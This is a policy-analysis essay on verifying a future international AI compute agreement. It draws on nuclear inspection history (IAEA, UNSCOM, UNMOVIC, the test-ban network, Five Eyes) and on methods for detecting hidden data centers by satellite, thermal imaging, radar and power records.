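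The same day, Iran told the IAEA of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

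Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, made their return less likely. Iran's last known stock of highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms at 60% purity. Grossi has estimated that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By mid-November 2026, they had not done so for 17 months. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

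The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran refuses to discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. Its ambassador told the IAEA's board that blaming Iran for the gap reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Grossi says that access is a legal obligation regardless (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran also protested to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential.

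Iran's arguments serve its interest in keeping its uranium hidden, but a state that expects an air raid also has a real reason not to disclose where its most valuable material is. The attackers' own intelligence agencies cannot easily obtain this information themselves, because satellite images of a tunnel entrance do not show how much uranium is inside.

### UNSCOM in Iraq: when the help went both ways

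The United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, had closer ties to national intelligence than any other inspectorate. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometers. The IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq had accepted these terms and could not sell its oil freely until it complied, but it often admitted to a program only after inspectors had uncovered it.

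UNSCOM had few resources of its own and depended mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. The United States provided a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, which American pilots flew over Iraq for UNSCOM, and France later contributed Mirage aircraft. The inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), and by the summer of 1992 they were running out of leads.

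Problems with borrowed staff appeared early. In 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, objected and later recalled that he had stopped the practice.

By 1996 UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq kept moving documents and equipment just ahead of the inspectors. With American help, it brought in commercial radio scanners and recorded the coded messages of the units responsible. These units also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help someone find and kill him as well as lead inspectors to a hidden archive. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the monitoring continued on and off for nearly three years.

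UNSCOM's leaders had asked for this operation, but they did not control what happened to the results. American officials gave them the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest (Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*). Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the collection and was sharing nothing with UNSCOM. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus, denied this. Press reports alleged that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for four days of air strikes in December 1998.

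A separate American operation used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment but did nothing for disarmament. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links, which travel in narrow beams that aircraft and satellites have trouble picking up. An American official explained that the United States had not wanted to depend on a multinational body that might not last. The CIA told Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff wouldn't interfere, but nobody told Ekeus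 or Butler.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But American spokesmen who had issued flat denials weeks earlier declined to repeat them. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring in October, and UNSCOM had left the country just before the December air strikes. But the revelations made it very hard for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and governments that had dismissed this as propaganda now had to admit that it was partly true. Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and by the end of the year the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM.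 Inspectors did not work in Iraq again until November 2002. For nearly four years, American agencies lost both the inspectors' findings and whatever they had been collecting without the inspectors' knowledge.

### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

Blix came out of retirement to lead the replacement, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Under the organizational plan that the United Nations (2000) published that April, most inspectors would now be UN staff, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC, so it could buy its equipment instead of borrowing it.

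Under the plan, governments could give intelligence only to Blix or to a single office. The official in charge would analyze each item critically and share sensitive ones only with Blix and the people he named. The flow "must be one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC, and could concern only the weapons that UNMOVIC was looking for. UNMOVIC staff could ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what else would be useful. Blix added that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop electronically, even if its mandate allowed it, and that anything inspectors happened to learn about Iraq's ordinary armed forces would stay confidential. He later acknowledged that Saddam had good reason to fear that inspectors would pass such details to foreign agencies, which could use them to choose targets.

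The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group specializing in nuclear programs, considered the one-way rule shortsighted. It argued that if inspectors report back on what they found, an intelligence agency can learn which of its sources are unreliable and send better tips, and a government can prosecute companies that sold forbidden equipment. The institute distinguished such feedback from using inspectors to gather intelligence outside their mandate.

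The quality of the tips in 2002 and 2003 gives this argument some support. UNMOVIC carried out about 700 inspections, and Blix recalled that only three visits to sites named by intelligence agencies produced anything: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads (IAEA Bulletin (2004)). Many of the other inspections did not follow a tip, so they are not all evidence of bad intelligence. Even these finds were ambiguous. The documents were in a private home, which fitted a theory that Iraq was dispersing its archives among individuals, but Blix thought that a scientist might simply have taken work home. He said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that inspectors never found a second such stash.

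Some of the intelligence was false. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared them with genuine papers from Niger's government and told the Security Council on 7 March that they were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date. Several Western intelligence services had shared the claim with one another, which made it seem better supported than it was.

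An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, claimed that trucks carrying germ-warfare laboratories drove through a building near Baghdad. Inspectors went there in February 2003 and found a wall blocking the route he had described. He later admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

In both cases inspectors quickly did what the agencies had failed to do. The results were available to Washington before the invasion began on 20 March, but they changed nothing. Blix later complained that the Americans had trusted the defectors in their own intelligence more than the inspectors (Deutsche Welle's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*). Feedback from inspectors helps an agency correct its mistakes only if its government is willing to hear about them.

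Limited feedback still seems worth allowing. An inspectorate could tell the state that sent a tip whether the equipment was there, but withhold floor plans, names, security arrangements and anything else it saw. A total ban on feedback would hide little, since a state with satellites can usually see that inspectors have visited a site.

### Who would do the inspecting

An agreement does not need a body like the IAEA. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and distinguishes three models. States can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. A treaty can also create its own inspectorate, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, or delegate the work to an existing body, as the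 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did to the IAEA.

Bilateral treaties used mutual inspection in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, international bodies supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate, probably because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. All ten clauses protecting national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment came from bilateral treaties. Protecting satellite monitoring in an AI agreement among many states would therefore be new.

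International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose building on this for AI with a new organization that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to make a formal accusation, which governments have been reluctant to do when the suspect has a powerful ally.

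The figures came out of a two-day research event and describe what negotiators wrote down, not how well it worked, so they can't show that an international inspectorate would catch more cheating. The paper also notes ways AI differs from older cases. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, AI changes faster than inspection protocols usually do, and an AI engineer can earn several times an inspector's salary. That pay gap would tempt an inspectorate to borrow experts from governments and companies, as UNSCOM did. UNSCOM's cameras were a remote monitoring network of the kind the paper recommends, so an AI version would need rules on who builds and services the sensors.

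### An invented tip about a hidden AI cluster

Suppose thirty states agree to declare every cluster above 10,000 H100s. A technician tells an agency in one of them, Northland, that a former paper mill in another, Southland, holds 20,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about two weeks.

If Northland passes on everything it knows, such as the layout of the server hall, Southland may identify the technician as the source, but the address alone would give the inspectorate little reason to believe the report. The usual solution is to find less sensitive evidence that supports the same conclusion. The cluster would need around 20 megawatts, so a commercial satellite picture might show new transformers and rows of coolers. Northland could send the picture, the address and the estimated number of chips to the one official authorized to receive intelligence,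 without mentioning the technician.

That official should test the tip, whatever Northland's reputation. The inspectorate would buy its own images, as the IAEA did for Dair Alzour, and consider whether the mill could be a cryptocurrency mine. It could ask other governments what they know. If two of them confirm the story, the official should find out whether they have separate sources or heard it from Northland, because the Niger story also seemed to have several sources.

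Southland has a right to answer the allegation, but the timing matters more than it did in the nuclear cases. Syria needed seven weeks to clear its site, but a few trucks could remove Southland's most valuable servers in days, and the forbidden run might be over within two weeks. Inspectors should therefore present the allegation when they arrive, or at most a day or two before, while satellites watch the loading docks. They would show Southland the images so that it has something specific to rebut. Southland might produce purchase records, chip serial numbers or a contract with a cryptocurrency company, which the inspectors would then check, as the IAEA checked Iran's story about second-hand parts.

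Chips leave behind no equivalent of uranium particles, so if the racks are empty, inspectors would have to rely on evidence from the building, much as the IAEA relied on the Syrian water pipes. Large-scale training needs very fast connections between chips, which cryptocurrency mining does not. Dense optical cabling in an empty hall with 20 megawatts of cooling would therefore be difficult to explain as a cryptocurrency mine. It would support a finding that the hall was "very likely" used for large-scale training, but would not prove it.

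Inside, the inspectors would count chips and examine the wiring, but they would not copy model weights or customers' data. They would tell Northland whether they had found an undeclared cluster, but nothing about the locks, guards or network, because those details would mainly help someone planning a theft or an attack. If they left a monitoring device behind, neither Northland nor any other single government should have built it. Southland should be able to open a randomly chosen copy of the device and look for hidden antennas.

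If the hall turned out to contain paper machines, the inspectorate would report that it found no cluster there on that date, without certifying that Southland has none. Northland's agency would then have to decide whether its technician had lied, made a mistake or described a cluster that had already moved.

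## Sharing what is detected: the nuclear test-ban network and the Five Eyes alliance

A tip like Northland's goes from one agency to one official, and the other members of the agreement learn only what the inspectorate reports. States can share more widely. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty gives every member the readings from a worldwide network of sensors. The Five Eyes alliance shares much more sensitive material, but only among five countries.

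### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to ban all nuclear tests in talks from 1958 to 1963. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering at most three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and President John F. Kennedy was asking for seven. The Americans had wanted 20 in 1960 and lowered their demand to seven only in February 1963, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*.

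Inspections mattered because of underground tests. Explosions in the air or the sea could be identified by their sound waves or radioactive debris, but a deep underground test sent out only seismic waves, as earthquakes do. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the one accepted way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. But with small events, background noise could hide the first movement. Western experts also worried that a Soviet station operator could reverse the recording by switching a few wires.

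When experts from both sides met in July 1958, they had records of only one contained underground test. In 1959 Carl Romney, a U.S. Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

Part of the error lay in converting an event's seismic magnitude $m$ into an explosive yield $Y$ in kilotons. American experts were apparently using the first of these formulas, while later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave the second:

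$$m = 3.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y, \qquad m = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y.$$

In 1960 the United States proposed banning tests above magnitude 4.75, which corresponds to about 19 kilotons under the first formula and 2.5 under the second. Soviet tests shook the ground much harder than the Americans had assumed, so small ones were easier to detect.

Other findings added to the doubt. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. In December 1961, an American test 350 meters down in a New Mexico salt dome produced signals that seemed to come from a depth of about 130 kilometers. The test would have counted as an earthquake under criteria that Moscow had proposed.

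In 1962 American researchers estimated that 10 to 15 seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Seven inspections a year would have covered about half to 70% of them, and three would have covered 20% to 30%. Seismologists could not say which share was enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

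Khrushchev maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying. A misunderstanding made things worse. After two conversations in 1962 with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, Soviet officials apparently believed that Washington would settle for two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. There had been no interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* also lists inspection procedures and the number, location and quality of seismic stations as open issues.

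Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought geography could help the two sides compromise. In his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, with at most four in any year, plus 10 in the Kuriles alone, with at most three in any year. Khrushchev could have said that he had kept to an average of three a year nationwide, and the Americans could have carried out up to seven in a single year.

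In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory, but did not ban underground tests. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, so exaggerated technical doubts had helped to defeat the wider ban. Congress was also hostile to a full ban, and it is unclear whether Khrushchev still wanted one by 1963.

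### A network that reports to every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes that the treaty was still not in force in September 2026, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that only 35 of them had done so by mid-2025. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, is still a preparatory commission, but it already operates the monitoring network.

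The network uses four kinds of sensor. The numbers come from the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* and the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Stations | What they detect | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | Waves through the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Seismic, auxiliary | The same, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
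| Infrasound | Very low sound in the atmosphere | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations. A certified station has met the technical specifications but may still break down. In 2024 the primary seismic stations delivered about 88% of the data they should have. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, yet the network first achieved full ocean coverage after a repair in 2026 (the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*).

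Each host country owns and operates its stations. The readings travel over a closed communications network to a data center in Vienna, where software and analysts combine them into lists of events. The CTBTO then makes both the raw readings and the analysis available to every country that has signed the treaty. It is not allowed to say whether anyone has broken the treaty, which leaves verification to the member states.

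North Korea's six announced nuclear tests have been the network's best trial so far, and it detected all of them. Analysts used data from 22 stations to locate the first, in October 2006, to within an area of 880 square kilometers. For the last and largest, in September 2017, they used data from 189 stations and narrowed the area to 109 square kilometers. The estimate improved partly because the network had new stations and partly because the explosion was larger. The CTBTO shared the data in near real time.

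These tests were an easier case than the one that worried negotiators in 1963, because North Korea announced them and wanted the world to know. Richards and Zavales estimate that the primary stations can locate events in Eurasia or North America down to about magnitude 3.25. By the formula for the old Soviet test site, that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 25 tons, although the formula comes from much larger tests and setting off the explosion in a cavity would muffle the signal.

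The network and its organization had cost about $3.1 billion by 2025. The United States nevertheless keeps its own detection service, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which has more than 3,600 sensors around the world. The center contributes six seismic stations to the international network and reports its other findings to American authorities. The United States therefore has access to the network's shared data and to much that other members lack.

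### How a member can ask for an inspection

*Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website, describes how some governments objected during the negotiations to any role for national technical means, because countries with better satellites and sensors could use them selectively against others. The United States insisted on a role for them. Under the compromise in the treaty text, published by the CTBTO, a state may base its request on network data, on "relevant technical information" from its own national technical means, or on both.

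Suppose the network records a small tremor near an old test site, and the readings alone don't show whether it was an earthquake. A government with good satellites could strengthen its request considerably by adding pictures of fresh drilling and new cables there. As under the ABM Treaty, the government must have gathered its own information in keeping with international law. The American analysis counts satellites, ships, aircraft and ground sensors as national technical means. A spy's report doesn't fit the test-ban treaty's wording well, since it is not technical information.

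The accused state hears of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to explain the event. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must then vote for the inspection. If they do, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice and begin with the least intrusive methods. The host may protect secrets unrelated to the inspection but must try to show its compliance another way. The inspectors have 60 days, which the Council can extend by 70, and they need separate approval to drill. A state that makes an abusive request can temporarily lose its right to ask for inspections.

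Nobody has used this procedure, because inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. The timetable suits a nuclear test because the test leaves broken rock and radioactive gas underground. Someone can move servers out of a building in a few days, so an AI agreement that copied Article IV would need a much faster vote, or inspections that went ahead unless the Council stopped them.

### What the Five Eyes share, and on what terms

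The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their signals intelligence partnership grew from the UKUSA Agreement, which Britain and the United States concluded in 1946 and the other three later joined. Under the agreement, the two governments were to exchange intercepted messages, decryptions, translations and code-breaking methods, withholding material only as an exception.

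The agency that produces a report controls who receives it. Partners need its permission to pass the report outside the group, and markings on the document list the governments that may read it. The United States can also mark a document as closed to all foreigners, including the other four members. If the NSA intercepted a conversation about a hidden data center and sent it to Canada, Canada could not give it to an international inspectorate without the NSA's permission. This rule frustrates outsiders, but without it agencies would share much less, because each would have to trust everyone its partners might share with.

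Closed sharing is also less credible. Five governments may make the same accusation based on one American intercept, as several intelligence services once repeated the Niger uranium story, and outsiders cannot tell that it has only one source. The accused country can dismiss such an accusation much more easily than a seismic record that 153 countries can download. When the five countries warned in June 2026 that Chinese military intelligence was posing as recruiters on professional networking sites, China's foreign ministry answered that the bloc itself engaged in extensive espionage, as Berger (2026) reports in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*.

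Even partners depend on the goodwill of the largest supplier of intelligence. The United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand in the 1980s, after New Zealand barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which is not a Five Eyes member, for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described allies and partners as reassessing their intelligence needs and vulnerabilities and trending toward autonomy. Interruptions like these give them good reason to do so. An ally that relied on American intelligence to check an AI agreement could lose its means of verification over an unrelated dispute.

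### What members of an AI agreement could share

A station in the test-ban network can detect a nuclear test in another country, whether or not that country cooperates, because the ground carries the signal of an explosion across borders. Training an AI model produces no such signal, so an AI network would have to rely on satellites, instruments inside data centers, and records.

Satellite images would be the easiest to share. An international secretariat could buy them from commercial companies and send the same pictures to every member, without exposing the capabilities of any country's spy satellites. The test-ban treaty mentions satellite monitoring as a possible later addition.

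Power use is harder. A meter owned by the host country could send readings from a declared data center to all members, as a seismic station does. But this would raise a worry similar to the one about switched wires, since an operator could bring in extra power through a cable that bypasses the meter. Detailed readings would also show competitors how busy a company's machines were, so members might receive only daily totals while the secretariat kept the finer data. Metering would not reveal undeclared sites.

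Chip inventories could help there. Suppose manufacturers report shipping 500,000 advanced chips to a country, but its declared data centers and scrapping records account for only 470,000. The missing 30,000 would be enough for a large secret cluster. Every member could calculate that shortfall, though the inventory would not show where the chips were or whether they were in one place. It would be less reliable for chips that were smuggled, made by a factory that underreported its output, or sold before the count began.

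Daley sketches a similar arrangement for the United States and China, in which a jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when they don't match. He warns that each added measure of assurance may expose something strategically valuable. Sharing seismic data carried less of this risk. Scientists already exchanged it, and 22 countries have agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings.

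States would almost certainly keep intercepts, agents' reports, cyber intelligence and their sharpest satellite images to themselves, or share them only within groups like the Five Eyes. Like Northland, a state could still use this intelligence to decide where to look and then base its request on shared data. An AI agreement might also drop the requirement that national information be technical, because a whistleblower could be the best source on a hidden data center. Requests would then be easier to make and to fabricate, so the penalty for abusive requests would matter more.

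### Countries that can't check for themselves

Every member of the test-ban treaty has a right to "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to the stored data. Yet in 2025, 34 of the 187 signatories had no access, and others made little use of the data they received. Because the CTBTO is not allowed to declare a violation, a government without seismologists can have all the data and still not know what to conclude. The CTBTO supplies training, software and equipment to help countries get and use the data. Through one such program, 17 countries have set up or revived a national data center since 2022.

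The gap would be wider for AI because much of the evidence would be secret and, as Baker and colleagues warn, harder for third parties to verify. A country with no satellites or intercepts of its own might have to trust what the United States or China reports.

One answer is that such countries could let rivals check each other. The United States and China would each look hard for violations by the other and gain by exposing them, so a smaller state could follow their argument without paying for its own monitoring.

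This works better for accusations than for silence. Suppose a small country, Westland, thinks there is a 20% chance that a great power is hiding a large cluster. If there is one, the rival has a 30% chance of finding it and saying so. If there isn't, the rival has a 5% chance of accusing it anyway, through error or malice. After an accusation, Westland should raise its estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 60\%.$$

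If the rival accuses nobody, the estimate falls only to about 16%. If the rival makes false accusations 15% of the time, an accusation raises the estimate only to 33%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the rival's honesty and willingness to speak.

Governments have a mixed record of sharing intelligence promptly and accurately. Western governments followed the construction of Iran's plant at Fordow for years before telling the IAEA, and the United States gave inspectors forged documents about Iraq. A government that catches its rival cheating may prefer to protect its source, or to settle the matter privately in return for something it wants. The SALT commission handled complaints confidentially, so other countries often could not know about a dispute.

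Rivalry also does not ensure that violations are reported when both rivals want the same thing. In 1963 the great powers agreed to stop the nuclear tests that spread fallout around the world, but kept testing underground to develop weapons. The United States and China might likewise both exceed a limit on AI training, know about each other's violations, and prefer to say nothing because the limit still held everyone else back.

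Shared data would reduce these risks but not remove them. Westland could compare an accusation with the shared satellite images and the chip ledger, and ask the secretariat to explain what they showed. It could also pool money with other small states to hire analysts who answered to neither power. Those analysts would still miss a well-hidden site, but they could check a claim about a particular building and notice 30,000 missing chips even if Washington and Beijing both chose not to mention them.

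## Searching for hidden data centers by satellite, heat and power use

Westland's analysts might notice that 30,000 chips were missing, but someone would still have to find them. The difficulty depends mainly on how many chips are in one place. A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a large steel mill, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

### Why the search for existing chips fails first

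Koopmanschap and Barten based their July 2026 paper on the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. For each of three tasks (controlling monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones), they looked for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold below which a policy stops working.

They expect control of monitored chips to remain feasible at any threshold. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would show what the chips were doing, and if doubts remained, the operator could shut down the whole building. A lower threshold raises the cost of monitoring because more companies and governments could then break the rules, but it doesn't make any single chip harder to watch. This conclusion covers only specialized AI chips, since the paper leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

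Governments could also manage the supply of new chips, because so few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A very low threshold would eventually make secret chip factories worthwhile, but these factories would still be easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

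If monitors could account for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This search gets harder as the agreement's size threshold falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. If the search failed, monitors would see only the computing capacity that its owners chose to declare.

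Of the tasks covered by the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, finding hidden chips gets the least attention. Their tables list 15 kinds of policy for chips in monitored facilities, 11 for new chips and eight for hidden ones. Seven proposals call for on-site inspectors. Two of the eight, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, include no method of finding hidden sites. Counting policies is a crude measure of attention, and the proposals may include little on detection because there is little to suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that research should concentrate on detection, since progress may be easier on the other tasks.

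The table below shows the paper's ratings for three kinds of physical detection at four data center sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. The first rating in each cell assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and the second assumes that somebody is.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | works / partly | works / fails | fails / fails | fails / fails | Nobody's consent |
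| Aircraft and drones | works / partly | works / fails | partly / fails | fails / fails | Access to airspace |
| Power records | works / partly | partly / fails | partly / fails | fails / fails | The utility's cooperation |

They expect signals intelligence and vibration sensors to weaken in the same way, but don't say at what point either would stop working. Documents, informants and other sources of information also become scarcer as sites shrink, because a small site employs fewer people and attracts less notice.

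The satellite rating at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts (MW), rests on a single study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed four smaller ones, between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. The rating could also overstate what satellites can find, since classifying a sample of buildings is easier than searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten's ratings for concealed sites are even less certain. They conclude only that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

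### What satellite images show

Data centers and warehouses look similar from above because both are big buildings with flat roofs. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish data centers: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs for finding small sites, but it becomes less useful as the sites get smaller. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.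 A site with 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses a formula of this form:

$$P = \frac{n \times c}{k}$$

Here $P$ is the power of the computing equipment, $n$ the number of cooling units, $c$ the heat that each unit can remove, and $k$ an allowance for heat from other sources such as power supplies. Analysts can estimate $c$ from the size and number of each unit's fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Misidentifying the equipment can ruin the estimate. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts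 (GW).

The same approach works on Chinese sites, at least when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. In a satellite image from 18 August, Epoch AI noticed colored motion marks over some cooling-tower fans and took them as a sign that the building was operating.

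Some large data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, the main feature that analysts look for, even when the commercial operator has nothing to hide. Amazon's standard data center is built this way and can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as equipment packs more power into each square meter.

Two cases in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show how well images can test an owner's statements. On 21 April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not yet laid the foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial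 photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

In both cases, the observers already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or monitoring activity in finished ones. These images are better for tracking construction, because crews clear land, lay foundations and put up steel over many months. An image taken before the roof goes on may even show where the racks will stand. An agency that keeps old images could use them to see how a suspicious building was built. Clouds are a persistent problem in rainy regions.

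### Heat and radar

Infrared sensors measure heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they also work at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. This pattern can distinguish a busy data center from an office that cools down in the evening, but not necessarily from a cold store or a factory with night shifts.

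Thermal satellite images are getting sharper. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched on 30 March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, which might be enough to separate a warm row of chillers from the roof beside it. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page from the satellite's owner, SatVu, advertises the ability to detect when data centers start operating and to monitor them "regardless of weather". Clouds block thermal infrared as well as visible light, so the second claim is doubtful. For verification, the service would be more useful for showing that a supposedly empty or mothballed building is running.

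Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and darkness. They can track construction or show that a structure has appeared since the last pass. The IAEA used a radar image in this way to check what other states had told it about Dair Alzour. However, radar does not measure heat, and a data center's roof returns much the same echo as a warehouse's. Radar is most useful during weeks when ordinary cameras can't see a site that analysts already suspect.

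### How much of the world's AI hardware researchers have found

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That percentage dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The share has since tripled. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the group's latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46% (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). In late November, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

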